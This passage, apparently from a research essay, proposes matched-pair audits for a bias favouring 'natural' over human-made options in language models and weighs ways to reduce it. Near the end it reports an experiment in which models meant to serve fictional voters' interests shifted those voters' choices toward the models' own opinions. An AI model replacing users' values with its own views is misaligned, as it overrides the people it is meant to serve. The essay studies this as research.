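AI has no natural version, so those pairs would compare a person and an AI system that give the same advice and have the same record of accuracy.

As with the volcano and the aircraft, researchers should first ask only how good or bad the outcome is, then add a later decision that is the same in both versions, such as whether a government should remove the minerals from the sea. They should separately vary whether the decision requires action, so that they don't mistake a model's omission bias for deference to nature.

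Each model would answer every question twice, once to predict what the average person would say and once to give its own judgment. A sample of people would answer the same questions at about the same time. If people rate the natural versions higher, the model's two answers could combine in four ways:

| Model predicts that people favour the natural version | Model favours the natural version itself | Interpretation |
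|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It knows about the heuristic and applies it |
| Yes | No | It knows about the heuristic but doesn't apply it |
| No | Yes | It applies the heuristic without expecting it in people |
| No | No | It has learned neither |

Researchers would also need to rule out effects of wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A proper test would vary the labels and order of the options, reverse the yes-or-no questions, and use both ratings and choices. Some pairs should describe invented techniques with unfamiliar names, so that a model can't repeat an opinion it has read. Researchers could present these techniques as new in half of the descriptions and as in use for fifty years in the other half, to measure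 any separate penalty for novelty.

Ten pairs would be too few to detect the penalty reliably. If a model takes 0.8 points off human-made versions and its choices follow the formula, researchers would need about 50 different pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the penalty at the usual standard of statistical significance. A penalty of 0.2 points would require nearly 800. Repeating one question a thousand times can't replace different pairs, because it shows only how the model responds to that pair.

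Testing the same model at different stages of training would help locate the source of any penalty. A penalty already present after the initial training on text was probably learned from human writing. If it appears only in the chatbot, the later training is more likely responsible, and researchers could check the reward model for the same penalty.

### Reducing the penalty

Developers could try to prevent the penalty by hiding the cause of an outcome from raters. Raters would judge the death of 100 birds without learning whether a storm or an oil spill killed them, so they couldn't rate the deaths as worse because a company caused them. Hiding the cause is a good way to learn how bad outcomes are but a poor way to learn how people should act, because raters also wouldn't know whether anybody consented, broke a promise or took a reckless risk.

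Scoring only outcomes also works badly when some of them are unknown. A plant that people have eaten for centuries and a chemical first made last year may look equally safe in a short trial, but there is more evidence about the plant. The solution is to tell raters how long people have used each one and what the studies found, so that they don't have to guess its safety from its origin.

Deleting words such as "natural" and "artificial" from the training data would be less effective. Descriptions of human-made things also mention companies, laboratories and patents, and a model could attach the penalty to those words instead.

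Lee and colleagues tried four ways of getting models to think before answering, with mixed results. Models showed less omission bias when they reasoned step by step, or when they stated a moral principle and then applied it. The bias increased when they argued against their own tentative answer or imagined the situation in reverse. The two successful methods also made some models more likely to recommend action in both versions of a scenario, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

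Warning a model about a bias can also backfire. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias greatly reduced three models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. But the same kind of prompt lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent on tests of judgment biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. Preference for natural things seems more like a judgment bias, so telling a model to ignore naturalness might not work.

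The researchers had more success with activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. It reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent. One model lost almost none of its general ability, but another lost up to 19 percentage points on some tests when they steered it away from judgment biases. Nobody appears to have tried this on the naturalness heuristic. The sanctity pattern that Yu and colleagues found would be a risky target, because weakening it might also make a model indifferent to the desecration of graves.

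Matched-pair audits avoid these side effects because they only measure the penalty. A developer could run the test above before releasing a model and publish the size of the gap for each subject. To tell whether the gap is a mistake, the developer would still need the test for justified differences described in the previous section.

### Values people might want to keep

Some people would still prefer the natural version after such a test. A hiker might value a wild forest more than an identical planted one, while knowing that both hold the same birds and store the same carbon. Because the hiker isn't mistaken about outcomes, a developer who trains this preference out of a model overrules the hiker rather than correcting an error. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision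 makers*.

The votes in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues show how easily this could happen. On issues where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models' predictions for Republican voters matched the models' own views only 19 per cent of the time. When the models judged what would be best for those voters in the long term, the figure rose to nearly 62 per cent. For Democrats it fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. The voters were fictional, but the models were supposed to serve each person's interests and shifted many of their votes toward the models' own opinions.

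On questions with an expert consensus, including the safety of GM food, the same method raised Republican voters' agreement with the experts from 68 to 87 per cent. That looks more like a correction, because whether a food is safe is a question of fact. Whether a planted forest is worth as much as a wild one depends on a person's values, and a model that treats the two questions alike will sometimes replace those values while appearing to fix a mistake.

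Developers could instead ask raters to judge each matched pair twice, once immediately and once after seeing what the two versions share and hearing arguments on each side. If the preference disappears the second time, there is a good case for leaving it out of the model. If it persists, the model could score it separately from outcomes, consent and blame. In the example of the two medicines, decision-makers would then see that the plant medicine leads only because of the 0.8 points for its origin, and could decide whether that origin justifies up to 16 fewer cures per 100 patients.
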